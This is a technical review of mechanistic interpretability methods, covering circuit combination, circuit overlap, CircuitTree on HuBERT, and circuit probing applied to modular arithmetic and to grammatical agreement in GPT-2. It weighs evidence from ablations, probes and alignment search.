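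Combining circuits can also weaken an ability. Adding the reverse circuit to the echo circuit cuts accuracy on echo from 93 to 6 percent, even though every activation in the echo circuit is still there. Yet echo appears in a union that doesn't include its circuit. We would expect neither result if the circuits were self-contained parts.

The order of the circuits also matters, because activations outside the union are replaced with their averages from the first circuit's operation. Swapping the circuits can therefore change the result even though the union keeps the same activations. The order would not matter if zeros replaced the activations outside the union instead.

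### What overlap shows in GPT-2

Circuits for real language tasks also overlap. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) learned Gumbel-sigmoid masks over the weights of GPT-2 small and the connections between its attention heads and MLP blocks. It compared circuits for grammatical tasks: choosing between "himself" and "herself", choosing between "herself" and "themselves", and tasks that tested agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books").

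The two pronoun circuits shared 18.3 percent of their connections, measured as intersection over union. Their overlaps with a determiner circuit were somewhat lower, at 14.9 and 16.2 percent. Random masks of the same density would share about 1.5 percent, so all three overlaps are far above chance. The study concludes that similar tasks have similar circuits, though the differences are small.

The study also reports that the two pronoun circuits share only 0.91 percent of their weights, and suggests this is because connections guide a task while weights store the information it needs. But the published percentages and counts can't all be right. They imply that these two circuits have about 1.9 million weights together, while the figures for the determiner circuit allow at most 1.6 million.

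Overlap between circuits for different tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits for the same task overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty on every connection in the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both answered every test sentence correctly. They shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 percent.

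This second search penalized overlap, but the circuits also varied without that penalty. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits had 987 connections on average, and only 20 connections appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues still consider such circuits meaningful, but see each as one of many possible mechanisms for a task.

Low overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore weak evidence against reuse, because the searches may have found different circuits even if one circuit could serve both tasks. Other searches have been much more consistent. Csordás and colleagues found an average overlap of 93 percent between two masks trained for the same pair of image classes, and Mondorf and colleagues got identical circuits from five searches for the same string operation. But those five searches used continuous sparsification, which starts every switch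 at the same value and adds no noise, so their agreement doesn't show that no other circuit would work.

### From phoneme detectors to syllables

*CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), the largest attempt to combine circuits, uses the same method of masking weights and connections to prune HuBERT-base, a transformer pretrained on recorded speech. It produces 39 circuits, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants of English. Each circuit has a trained output layer and predicts whether a recorded syllable contains its sound. The recordings are 10,329 syllables from 20 speakers, each made up of a consonant and a vowel in either order, as in "ba" or "ab".

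Plain unions of two vowel circuits did clearly worse than the same circuits run separately. *CircuitTree* gives two reasons. First, the mask keeps 2 to 3 percent of the weights in some circuits and 15 to 20 percent in others, and a union of a sparse circuit and a dense one behaves like the dense one. Second, even when the densities are equal, a weight that one circuit needs can harm the other.

To reduce the first problem, the method gives each circuit a scale factor for each weight matrix. The factor is the geometric mean of the circuits' densities divided by the circuit's own density, limited to between 0.05 and 5. If two circuits keep 2 and 18 percent of a matrix, the geometric mean is 6 percent, so the factors are 3 and 1/3. This scaling changes the surviving weights from the values that HuBERT learned. Csordás and colleagues made their masks binary to prevent this kind of rescaling.

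The algorithm handles the second problem by trial and error. It goes through the matrices from input to output and tries replacing the circuits' separate masks for each matrix with their union. It keeps the union only if every circuit's F1 score stays within 0.02 of its score before the merge. Otherwise the circuits keep their separate masks for that matrix.

To combine more than two circuits, the method merges them in pairs, then merges the pairs into groups of four, and so on. The resulting tree records which matrices each group shares. If a union works for two vowels but fails when the method adds two more, the first two keep their shared version. For 15 vowels, merging this way takes 59 checks per matrix, compared with 119 when adding one vowel at a time.

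| Vowel circuits | Accuracy on 15 vowels |
|---|---|
| Separate | 82.3 |
| Merged one at a time | 77.9 |
| Merged in pairs | 81.8 |
| Merged by similarity | 82.2 |

*CircuitTree* compares these results with an accuracy of 86.4 percent for the complete HuBERT with a trained output layer. That figure matches the training accuracy in a companion study, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026). The companion study reports 79.8 percent on test data, so the merged circuits probably do at least as well as the complete model.

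The final system transcribes whole syllables, which no single circuit was trained to do. One circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The merged vowel circuits then select a vowel, the merged consonant circuits select a consonant, and a fixed template puts the two in order. The system gets 64.8 percent of syllables right, compared with 66.0 percent when all the circuits stay separate.

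The small loss shows that the circuits can share many matrices. The 99.5 percent figure counts every matrix that at least some of the sounds share, but only 30.3 percent of matrices have one version for all the sounds.

The ability to transcribe syllables comes from running a vowel detector and a consonant detector and writing down both answers. It doesn't come from merging the circuits, because the separate circuits transcribe syllables slightly better than the merged one. If the two detectors' errors are independent, 82 percent accuracy on vowels and 80 percent on consonants would give about 66 percent on syllables.

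The pruning may also have created part of each detector. In the companion study, masks on HuBERT identified 89.2 percent of vowels and 79.4 percent of consonants. Masks on a copy with random weights and a random output layer identified 77.3 and 57.4 percent. For vowels, choosing which random weights and connections to keep worked almost as well as training an output layer on the complete pretrained model. Pretraining clearly helps, especially with consonants, but a circuit that detects a vowel may not be one that HuBERT already used for that purpose.

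### Whether the original model combines its parts this way

A working union shows that two circuits are compatible under particular conditions. It doesn't show that the model combines them in the same way, and the unions that fail suggest that it doesn't. The full string-editing model contains both the reverse and echo circuits, and it performs each operation almost perfectly on command. If the two circuits interfere without the rest of the model, parts left out of the union must normally prevent the interference or select the right operation. In *CircuitTree*, the selection takes place outside HuBERT, in the comparison of the detectors' scores and in the template.

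Better evidence would come from ablating a circuit while the model performs a task with several steps. The string-editing model also learned nested commands such as "reverse echo A B C". The inner operation gives A B C C, so the right answer is C C B A. Suppose a researcher uses simple echo commands to find the circuit for echo, then removes it. If the model uses that circuit as a step in the nested command and the rest still works, the answer should change to C B A. If the model learned the combination separately, the answer should remain C C B A. Removing random sets of activations of the same size would show whether a damaged model tends to produce C B A anyway. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick have used circuit probing to test modularity on arithmetic, where the steps are easier to specify in advance.

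## Circuit probing tested on arithmetic with known answers

Arithmetic is a good test for a method that looks for intermediate variables, because a formula such as a² − b² has only a few candidates. In *Uncovering Causal Variables in Transformers Using Circuit Probing*, the first version of the paper that introduced the method, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained small transformers on three arithmetic problems and compared circuit probing with other techniques. Circuit probing found the variables that the problems required and rejected one that the model did not use, even though linear probes decoded it perfectly. The ablations are harder to interpret, because removing the neurons that circuit probing had selected for this unused variable also ruined the model's performance.

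### From a hypothesis to a circuit

The procedure starts with a guess about a variable and tests one block at a time:

1. Label every input with the value of the variable, such as "singular" or "plural", or a number from 0 to 112.
2. Choose an attention or MLP block and a token, and take the vector that the block adds to the residual stream at that token.
3. Give each neuron in the block (each column of its weight matrices) a switch. Keep the weights frozen and train the switches so that the block's outputs become similar for inputs with the same label and different for inputs with different labels. A penalty on open switches favours small circuits.
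4. Pick one output at random for each label. Classify the outputs for new inputs by the label of the nearest picked output.
5. Invert the mask, run the whole model without the circuit, and measure how well it still does its task.

Step 3 uses continuous sparsification, as in *Break It Down*. The classifier in step 4 has no trainable weights and gets one example of each label, so it can succeed only if the masked block already groups its outputs by label.

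In subnetwork probing, a mask over the model and an output layer learn a task together, which is how NeuroSurgeon implements it. Circuit probing has no output layer that could do part of the computation. It looks for a variable instead of a whole task, and because it searches one block at a time, it shows where in the model the variable appears. The drawback is that step 5 removes only one block's contribution, which may have little effect on the model if another block computes the same variable.

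The arithmetic models are one-layer versions of GPT-2 whose residual stream has 128 numbers per token. The attention block has two weight matrices, with 384 and 128 columns, so a mask over the columns has 512 switches. A linear probe that sorts the residual stream into 113 labels has 14,464 weights.

### A loss with the wrong sign

To group the outputs, step 3 uses the soft nearest neighbors loss. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, explain it by imagining that each output in a batch picks another output at random, with nearby outputs more likely to be picked. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the two have the same label, averaged over the batch:

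loss = −(1/b) · Σᵢ log( Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ / T) )

Here b is the number of outputs in the batch and dᵢⱼ is the distance between outputs i and j. The sum over j includes only the other outputs with the same label as i, while the sum over k includes all other outputs. A low temperature T makes the nearest outputs dominate the sums. Lepori and colleagues use cosine distance, which runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite vectors. Their formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to setting T to 1.

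The formula in their appendix also lacks the logarithm and the minus sign in the exponents. Omitting the logarithm affects only how much the loss changes, but omitting the minus sign makes it change in the opposite direction. The table shows this for an output with two neighbours, one with the same label and one with a different label.

| Distance to same label | Distance to different label | Loss of Frosst and colleagues | Loss as printed by Lepori and colleagues |
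|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.31 | −0.73 |

Because training lowers the loss, the original formula would favour the first arrangement, while the printed formula would favour the second, where outputs with the same label are far apart. The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint, perhaps from writing "distance" where the code computes similarity. The paper's text describes the loss correctly, and the search did group outputs by label.

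Frosst and colleagues also point out that the loss can be low when the outputs for one label form several clusters far apart, as long as each cluster contains only that label. The classifier in step 4 can still mislabel some of these outputs, because its one example of the label comes from a single cluster, and outputs in the others may be nearer to another label's example.

Lepori and colleagues checked whether the unusual loss alone explains the method's results by training a linear probe with the same loss and evaluating it the same way. The probe's accuracy was generally poor, and on the third arithmetic problem it failed to separate the variable the model needed from the one it didn't need.

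### Two ways to compute a² − b²

The first model learned to compute a² − b² modulo 113, the remainder after dividing a² − b² by 113. Its input is a, b and the number 113, where a and b are integers from 0 to 112, and it gives the answer at the last token. Lepori and colleagues trained it on 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it answered correctly on all the remaining pairs.

A network could compute a² − b² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by computing a + b and a − b and multiplying them. The table shows what each method found for the four candidate variables in the attention block. All numbers are percentages.

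| | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing accuracy | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment search success | 98 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the block's weights in the circuit | 53.3 | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's accuracy without the circuit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |

The results from every method favour the squares. Circuit probing's 99 percent accuracy is more informative than the linear probe's 100 percent, although chance accuracy is unusually high. Modulo 113, a number and its negative have the same square. For example, 111 is the negative of 2, and 111² = 12,321 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 113, the same as 2². (The paper misprints this example as 4² = 111².) The numbers from 1 to 112 form 56 such pairs, and 0 brings the number of labels to 57.

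If the block passed on only which number a is, its outputs for 2 and 111, which share the label 4, would lie in separate clusters. The classifier's example for that label would come from one of these clusters, so it would classify only one number per label correctly, or 57 of 113 (50.4 percent). An accuracy of 99 percent means that the circuit's outputs for 2 and 111 are close together.

A linear probe can reach 100 percent without this. It has separate weights for each label, and the weights for 4 can respond to both the direction for 2 and the direction for 111. The probe then does the squaring itself with a lookup table, just as it could memorize the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

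Circuit probing can't show whether the block has applied the minus sign, because b² and −b² group the inputs identically. The 99 percent result also doesn't show that the attention block does the squaring. Nothing in this task requires the model to distinguish 2 from 111, so it may have learned the same embedding for both, and the attention block would then only have to copy that embedding.

For a + b and a − b, the search returned an empty circuit. This makes sense if the block's output contains only the squares, because they don't determine the sum. Modulo 113, changing a from 2 to 111 leaves a² the same, but if b is 5, it changes a + b from 7 to 3. When no set of neurons groups the outputs by the variable, the penalty makes the empty circuit the best choice. Lepori and colleagues consider this a useful feature, but warn that circuit probing can't yet prove that a model does *not* implement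 a computation.

The ablations are weaker evidence than the fall from 100 to below 1 percent suggests. With 512 switches, the published shares correspond to 273 neurons for a² and 274 for −b², so the two circuits must share at least 35 neurons. Removing either circuit deletes more than half of the model's only attention block. Lepori and colleagues report no random-subnetwork control for any of the arithmetic models, so we don't know whether removing a random set of neurons of the same size would have been just as harmful.

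Accuracy on this task also doesn't show whether the ablation removed one variable cleanly or wrecked the whole block, because it would drop to about 1 percent either way. A model with the exact value of a² and no information about b could be right at most 1.8 percent of the time, since each nonzero square comes from only two of the 113 values of b. The block was certain to matter, because attention is the only way for information about a and b to reach the last token.

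### Replacing a value instead of removing it

Distributed alignment search provides better causal evidence here. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which uses gradient descent to look for a variable in any set of directions in activation space, not just in individual neurons. It rotates the activations for one input, replaces some of the rotated dimensions with those from a second input, and rotates the result back. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues replaced the search's remaining brute-force steps with learned parameters and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. Lepori and colleagues used this version.

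When a = 3 and b = 1, the answer is 8. If the chosen dimensions hold a², replacing them with those from an input with a = 5 should change the answer to 24. These replacements produced the correct new answer 98 percent of the time for a² and 99 percent for −b², but only 1 percent for a + b and a − b. A damaged model would very rarely give the one correct answer out of 113, so this is much stronger evidence than the ablations gave that the model uses information about the squares.

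But alignment search can't distinguish a² from a. If the chosen dimensions held a copy of a, and the MLP block squared it afterwards, replacing 3 with 5 would also change the answer to 24. Circuit probing can distinguish them, because a copy of a would give an accuracy of about 50 percent, so using both methods gives stronger evidence than using either alone.

Alignment search also requires a complete hypothesis about how the variables combine to give the answer, which nobody has for language modelling. Circuit probing requires a guess about only one variable. Alignment search may also find mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a study that argues this and a reply that disputes it.

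Counterfactual embeddings did badly on the same model. This technique uses gradient descent to change an activation vector until a trained probe outputs a different value. If the probe relies on the same information as the model, putting the new vector into the model should change the model's answer to match that value. For the two squares, the changed vectors always changed the output of both the linear and the nonlinear probes as intended, but the model gave the expected new answer only 1 percent of the time.

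Lepori and colleagues conclude that the new vectors are adversarial examples, which fool the probe while destroying the information that the model needs. Without that explanation, the result would suggest that the model doesn't use the squares. The technique has worked better on language. In *What if This Modified That?* (2021), vectors produced using a probe for sentence structure consistently shifted a model's predictions for a hidden word in the direction that the new structure implied. Shifting the probabilities of some words is easier than producing one exact number, which may account for part of the difference.

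Lepori and colleagues also tested their conclusion without a probe, by training the model further on new problems. It learned to compute a² faster than a model with random starting weights, but a + b more slowly. Both results are expected if the model already represents the squares but not the sums.

Such independent checks are necessary because knowing the formula isn't enough to tell how a network computes it. Even for plain modular addition, different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The "known answer" in this experiment is a choice between two candidates, and the evidence for the squares is that several methods with different weaknesses gave the same result.

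### A variable that two tasks share

The second model learned two tasks. Each input contains a task marker, three numbers from 0 to 112 (*a*, *b* and *c*), and a separator, where the model gives its answer. Both tasks depend on *a* modulo 29. Task 1 also depends on *b* modulo 31, and Task 2 also depends on *c* modulo 23.

Circuit probing and linear probes both decoded the two variables that the current task required and found no evidence of the third. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units also decoded the third variable with high accuracy. The attention block may pass on some information about all three numbers, so this result isn't necessarily an error, but it would mislead anyone who took decodability as a sign of use. Alignment search succeeded 93 or 94 percent of the time for the required variables.

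Counterfactual embeddings failed again. Changing the variable that a task ignores should not change the answer, but the model kept its original answer only about 2 percent of the time, no more often than when the researchers changed a variable that the task requires.

Lepori and colleagues then removed the circuits. If the model computes a modulo 29 once for both tasks, removing that circuit should ruin performance on both. Removing the circuit for b or c should mainly hurt the task that uses that variable. For this second prediction, they compared circuit removal with concept erasure, which removes a variable from the activations, as Elazar and colleagues did in *Amnesic Probing*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column is for the task that does not use the erased variable.

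| Variable removed | Task 1 after ablation | Task 2 after ablation | Other task after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 29, circuit found on Task 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| a mod 29, circuit found on Task 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | – |
| b mod 31 (only Task 1 uses it) | 3.2 | 28.1 | 2.9 |
| c mod 23 (only Task 2 uses it) | 48 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

The last two rows show a double dissociation, the pattern that *Break It Down* looked for. Each ablation almost eliminates correct answers on the task that uses the variable but leaves a substantial share of answers correct on the other task (28.1 and 48 percent). Alignment search could hardly have succeeded 93 percent of the time if the model had often been wrong before ablation, so each ablation must also have removed about half or more of the correct answers on the other task.

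The separation also holds for only part of the block. The circuits for b and c are mostly distinct in the matrix that computes the attention heads' queries, keys and values, but overlap almost completely in the matrix that combines the heads' results. Lepori and colleagues therefore ablated neurons only in the first matrix. This choice is reasonable because they based it on the overlap and not on the size of the ablation effect, but the result applies only to that matrix. The circuit for b lies largely in one head and the circuit for c in another, although both extend into other heads.

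The first two rows are what we would expect if the model computes *a* modulo 29 once and uses it in both tasks. They would look the same if removing these circuits did more general damage, which a random-subnetwork control could have ruled out. Reuse would also be unsurprising here, because *a* is always in the same position and the answer always comes at the same token. The model therefore needs no extra routing to share the computation, unlike the double-addition networks of Csordás and colleagues.

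Concept erasure did not reveal the separation. *LEACE* (2023), the erasure method in this comparison, relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. It makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. This means removing one direction when there are two labels, but for the 31 possible values of b modulo 31, it may mean removing up to 30 of the residual stream's 128 directions, and the other task may depend on some of them.

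This could explain why erasing a variable from one task ruined the other. The comparison also somewhat favours circuit probing, because the ablations were limited to the matrix where the circuits differ, while erasure acted on activations that combine everything the block has computed. Still, the ablations revealed a difference between the two variables that erasure did not.

### A circuit that forms before the model generalizes

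The third model learned a² + b modulo 113 from a third of the possible pairs. It soon got its training examples right, but its accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed quickly to nearly 100 percent by pass 17,500. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that small transformers start building a general mechanism for modular addition long before their accuracy on new examples jumps. They worked out the networks' complete algorithm, which converts numbers into rotations around a circle, and used it to follow the training. The networks first memorized examples, then gradually built the general mechanism, and finally removed the memorized answers.

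Such a complete analysis is difficult for many other problems. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some modular operations have no known analytical algorithm to compare a network with. It therefore tracks how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies and whether sines or cosines dominate. But the best indicator depends on the operation. Frequency concentration works well for addition, and the balance of sines and cosines works well for multiplication. Circuit probing only requires a researcher to guess one intermediate variable.

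Lepori and colleagues looked for a² in the attention block throughout training. Circuit probing accuracy rose gradually and exceeded 90 percent before training pass 10,000, when the model was still far from generalizing perfectly. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the mechanism forms gradually and is complete before the model's accuracy reflects it. Alignment search also showed that a² came to influence the answers as training progressed.

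A linear probe, in contrast, decoded a² perfectly almost from the start, but this doesn't show that the model had the variable long before it could generalize. The lookup table explains this result too. To memorize its training examples, the model must already bring information about a to the last token, and a linear probe can learn the square of each number from that. The probe's accuracy therefore shows when a becomes available, while circuit probing shows when the model begins to treat 2 and 111 alike.

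This task is also better suited to showing that the model computes a square. The numbers a and b come from the same vocabulary, and the answer depends on b itself, so the model has to distinguish 2 from 111 when they appear as b. It therefore can't give them identical embeddings, as the first model could.

To test selectivity, Lepori and colleagues searched the fully trained model for b², which computing a² + b doesn't require. The linear probe decoded b² with 100 percent accuracy. Circuit probing reached 54.9 percent, close to the 50 percent it would reach if the block only passed on which number b is.

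This is the best evidence in the three experiments that the mask doesn't learn the variable by itself. Unlike a random-model control, the search for b² used the same trained weights that gave over 90 percent for a², and the two variables are equally complicated functions of one input. The result therefore serves as a control task.

A mask could still produce a false positive on another model. Suppose a network arranges the values of b like 113 marks on a clock face with 0 at the top, as in modular addition. Then b and 113 − b are at the same height on opposite sides. If some neurons carried the height and others the horizontal position, a mask could remove the second group and make the outputs for b and 113 − b identical. Circuit probing would then find b² in a network that never squares b. The search evidently found no such mask here, but a grouping that appears only after deleting neurons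 doesn't prove that the whole block computes the variable.

### Ablating a variable that the model does not compute

The searches for a + b and a − b in the first model returned empty circuits, but the search for b² selected some neurons. Removing these neurons destroyed the model's performance, so b² would look just as important as a² from the ablation alone.

Lepori and colleagues answer that the low probing accuracy had already shown this circuit doesn't compute b², so nobody could predict what removing it would do. The answer is sound, and the damage has a plausible explanation. Neurons that carry b itself let the mask group inputs with the same b, which partly satisfies a loss that rewards grouping by b². The search may therefore keep those neurons even though it can't merge b with 113 − b. Removing them takes away the b that the model needs to compute a² + b.

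If this explanation is right, the ablation identified neurons that the model needs, but the label "b²" for them was wrong. Ablation can show that a set of neurons matters without showing which variable they carry. Labeling them first requires a successful decoding test, with a chance level that accounts for what the raw inputs already reveal. Alignment search did not lead to the same error, since it never showed b² as a cause of the model's answers at any point in training.

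The opposite combination is also possible, with accurate decoding, a clean random control and very little damage. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on human choices in dilemmas where a self-driving car must endanger one of two groups. They estimated how much weight the model gave to each kind of character, such as a child or a criminal, and added up the weights for each group. They probed for which group had the higher total.

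In the second layer's MLP block, circuit probing decoded this variable with 95.1 percent accuracy from 45 of 256 neurons. Always guessing the more common answer would be right 77.7 percent of the time. Removing the 45 neurons lowered the model's agreement with the variable from 92.1 to 90.8 percent, while removing 45 random neurons had almost no effect.

The effect is therefore specific to those neurons, but Goel and colleagues calculate that it amounts to only 8.3 percent of the model's margin over guessing. An effect this small doesn't justify their description of circuit probing as a way to find the neurons that "causally implement" the model's moral hierarchy. The variable is nearly the same as the model's final decision, so it should be easy to decode shortly before the output. Most of the decision either happens elsewhere or survives because other neurons carry the same information.

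## Circuit probing of grammatical agreement in GPT-2

After the arithmetic tests, Lepori and colleagues applied circuit probing to the pretrained models GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Medium (24 layers). They looked for a variable suggested by English grammar, whether the subject is singular or plural. In GPT-2 Small, they found a circuit in one attention block whose removal damaged agreement, while removing random parts of the same block did not. In GPT-2 Medium, they found no such circuit for subject-verb agreement.

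### Sentences with distractors

An English verb agrees with its subject in number, so "the keys to the cabinet" continues with "are". The word "cabinet" is a distractor, another noun that might lead a model to choose "is". Reflexive pronouns agree in the same way with the noun they refer to (the referent), as in "the consultants injured themselves". Lepori and colleagues generated sentence beginnings, or prefixes, from templates that Marvin and Linzen had published in 2018:

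| Agreement | Distractors | Prefix | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb | 1 | the farmers that the taxi driver admires | are |
| Subject-verb | 1 | the consultant that the skaters like | is |
| Subject-verb | 2 | the customer that the skaters like and the ministers hate | is |
| Reflexive | 1 | the consultants that the parents loved doubted | themselves |
| Reflexive | 1 | the mechanics thought the pilot hurt | herself or himself |
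| Reflexive | 2 | the surgeon that the chefs love and the parents admire hated | herself or himself |

For each kind of agreement, masks were trained on 2,000 prefixes with one distractor and tested on 1,000 others. Each prefix was labeled "singular" or "plural" according to its subject or referent. The search covered every attention and MLP block in turn, using the block's output at the last token of the prefix, where the model has to predict the verb or pronoun.

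After removing a circuit, the researchers compared the model's scores for "is" and "are" as the next token. They counted the model as right if the correct verb scored higher than the other, even if a third word scored higher than both. For reflexives, they compared "themselves" separately with "himself" and "herself". They also tested the ablated model on prefixes with two distractors, which were absent from the masks' training data.

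In all of the paper's example prefixes for subject-verb agreement, the subject is the second word, which allows the same shortcut as in *Break It Down*. The reflexive prefixes are less open to this shortcut because the referent is sometimes a later word, such as "pilot" in the table.

### Layer 6 of GPT-2 Small

Removing the circuit in layer 6's attention block (counting from 0) reduced accuracy more than removing the circuit in any of the other 23 blocks. This was true for subject-verb agreement and for reflexives with either pronoun. Accuracy also fell on prefixes with two distractors. Lepori and colleagues call the drops substantial but show them only in plots.

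As a control, they removed five random subnetworks from the same block. Each had as many weights in every matrix as the circuit but contained none of the circuit's neurons. Removing them did not hurt agreement, so the damage from removing the circuit doesn't come simply from the number of weights deleted. The arithmetic experiments had left that possibility open. Two searches with different sentences led to the same block, which also supports the result, since two random choices among the 24 blocks would match only one time in 24.

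The paper also lists the 15 most likely next tokens for two prefixes. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model ranks "were" third, with "are" and "have" further down. Ablating the circuit moves "were" to last place, below "was" and "is", and removes "are" and "have" from the list. After "The book from the executives", the intact model's list contains "was" and "is", which ablation replaces with "were" and "are". Most other tokens, such as "and", "who" and the comma, stay on the lists, so the ablation did not broadly damage the model.

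In both examples, the verbs shift towards the number of the nearer noun. The accuracy score can't show whether this is typical. Suppose that half of the subjects are plural and that half of the distractors match their subject in number. Three idealized models would then score as follows:

| Rule the model follows | Distractor matches | Distractor differs | All prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the subject | 100 | 100 | 100 |
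| Agree with the nearer noun | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always prefer "is" | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The second model still uses grammatical number but takes it from the wrong noun, while the third doesn't use number at all. Both would look equally damaged in the overall score, so separate scores for distractors that match the subject in number and distractors that differ from it would show much more about what the circuit does.

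Lepori and colleagues also argue that the subject's number reaches the last token in layer 6. An MLP block processes each token separately, so it can group its outputs by the subject's number only if that information is already at the token. Circuit probing accuracy for the MLP blocks rises after layer 6, which they take to suggest that the information is present only after this layer. But their linear probes decoded the number early, and their accuracy stayed at ceiling throughout the network, so some information about the subject must arrive before layer 6, perhaps in a form that later blocks hardly use.

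### The same heads but different neurons

The circuits for subjects and referents barely overlap, which surprised Lepori and colleagues because both circuits are in the same block. Yet three of the block's 12 attention heads (0, 3 and 7) seem to matter most for both. Each head has 64 neurons each for its queries, keys and values, so two circuits can use the same head without sharing a neuron.

Whether two tasks share a circuit may therefore depend on the size of the parts being compared. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights. With one of their two methods for ranking parts, circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks had an average intersection over union of 0.56 between tasks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had almost no overlap, except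 between two sets of questions from the same benchmark.

Other evidence suggests that different kinds of agreement do share individual units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven models, including GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. They measured how much each unit, a single number in the residual stream, differs between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the top 1 percent for each grammatical phenomenon. On average, the sets for different kinds of agreement shared about 15 to 23 percent of their units. Agreement sets shared 6 to 8 percent with the sets for other phenomena, compared with 1 percent expected by chance.

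These results don't necessarily conflict with the separate circuits in GPT-2 Small. A ranking keeps every unit that responds strongly, while the penalty in circuit probing favors dropping a neuron that others make redundant. Two sparse masks can therefore contain different neurons from a common pool. Two separate circuits can also write to the same part of the residual stream. A more direct test would be to remove the subject circuit and measure whether reflexive agreement gets worse.

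### Where the number of a noun comes from

Layer 6 may only pass on the subject's number, so Lepori and colleagues also searched for where the model first extracts a noun's number. They took prefixes such as "the farmer near the parents" and labelled each one by the number of its last noun, here plural, instead of the subject's. They then removed the resulting circuit and tested whether the model could still match the verb to the subject. This test is possible because the mask deletes weights, which are the same for every token, so a circuit found on "parents" is also missing when the model processes "farmer".

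In GPT-2 Small, removing the circuit in the first MLP block (layer 0) reduced agreement accuracy the most, nearly to chance. Removing random subnetworks of the same size made little difference. This is the experiment's best causal evidence because the search never used the subject's number as a label. If the mask had exploited some peculiarity of the last noun, removing the circuit should not have affected agreement with the subject.

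The same neurons might also carry other information about nouns. If later layers need that information to recognize "farmer" as the subject, losing it would damage agreement too. The lists of next tokens could help rule this out, but the paper gives them only for the layer 6 circuit.

In GPT-2 Medium, the largest drops came from the MLP blocks in layers 0 and 1. Lepori and colleagues place the circuit in layer 1 because removing random neurons did less damage there than in layer 0, but they think layer 0 also extracts grammatical number.

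### No subject-verb circuit in GPT-2 Medium

The results for reflexives were much the same in GPT-2 Medium as in GPT-2 Small. The attention block in layer 7 mattered most, and removing random subnetworks did no harm. For subject-verb agreement, no block stood out, and performance showed only small drops at the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several circuits in different blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly.

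Their accuracy-based scoring would make such redundancy hard to see. Suppose two circuits each raise the score of the correct verb by 1.5 relative to the wrong one. Together they give a margin of 3. Removing either leaves a margin of 1.5, so the model still answers correctly every time, and only removing both reduces it to guessing. One could test this explanation by removing the circuits in layers 7 and 18 together, or by measuring the margin as well as the accuracy.

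Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured the margin between the correct and wrong verbs in two sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout their training. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, it averaged 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. An ablation could remove 60 percent of this margin and still leave the correct verb four times as likely as the wrong one.

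They ranked MLP neurons with a gradient-based method, then tested the top candidates by replacing their activations with averages and with activations from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. In Pythia-1B, which is larger than GPT-2 Medium, 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal, and the circuit also works on sentences from Wikipedia. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) likewise found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard agreement benchmark.

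The Pythia results also make redundancy more plausible. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training, but the circuit kept changing. Two heads controlled agreement early on, and a different head controlled it later. When two heads perform the same function, a search that removes one block at a time can underestimate the importance of both. GPT-2 Medium may have finished training with this kind of redundancy.

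A near-zero drop can also be misleading when other directions carry the same information as the deleted one, as Jiang (2026) demonstrates in *Refit the Probe*. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On two of the tasks, deleting the single direction that a linear probe used lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. A new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the first, so other directions still carried the information, and the small drop didn't show that the networks could do without it.

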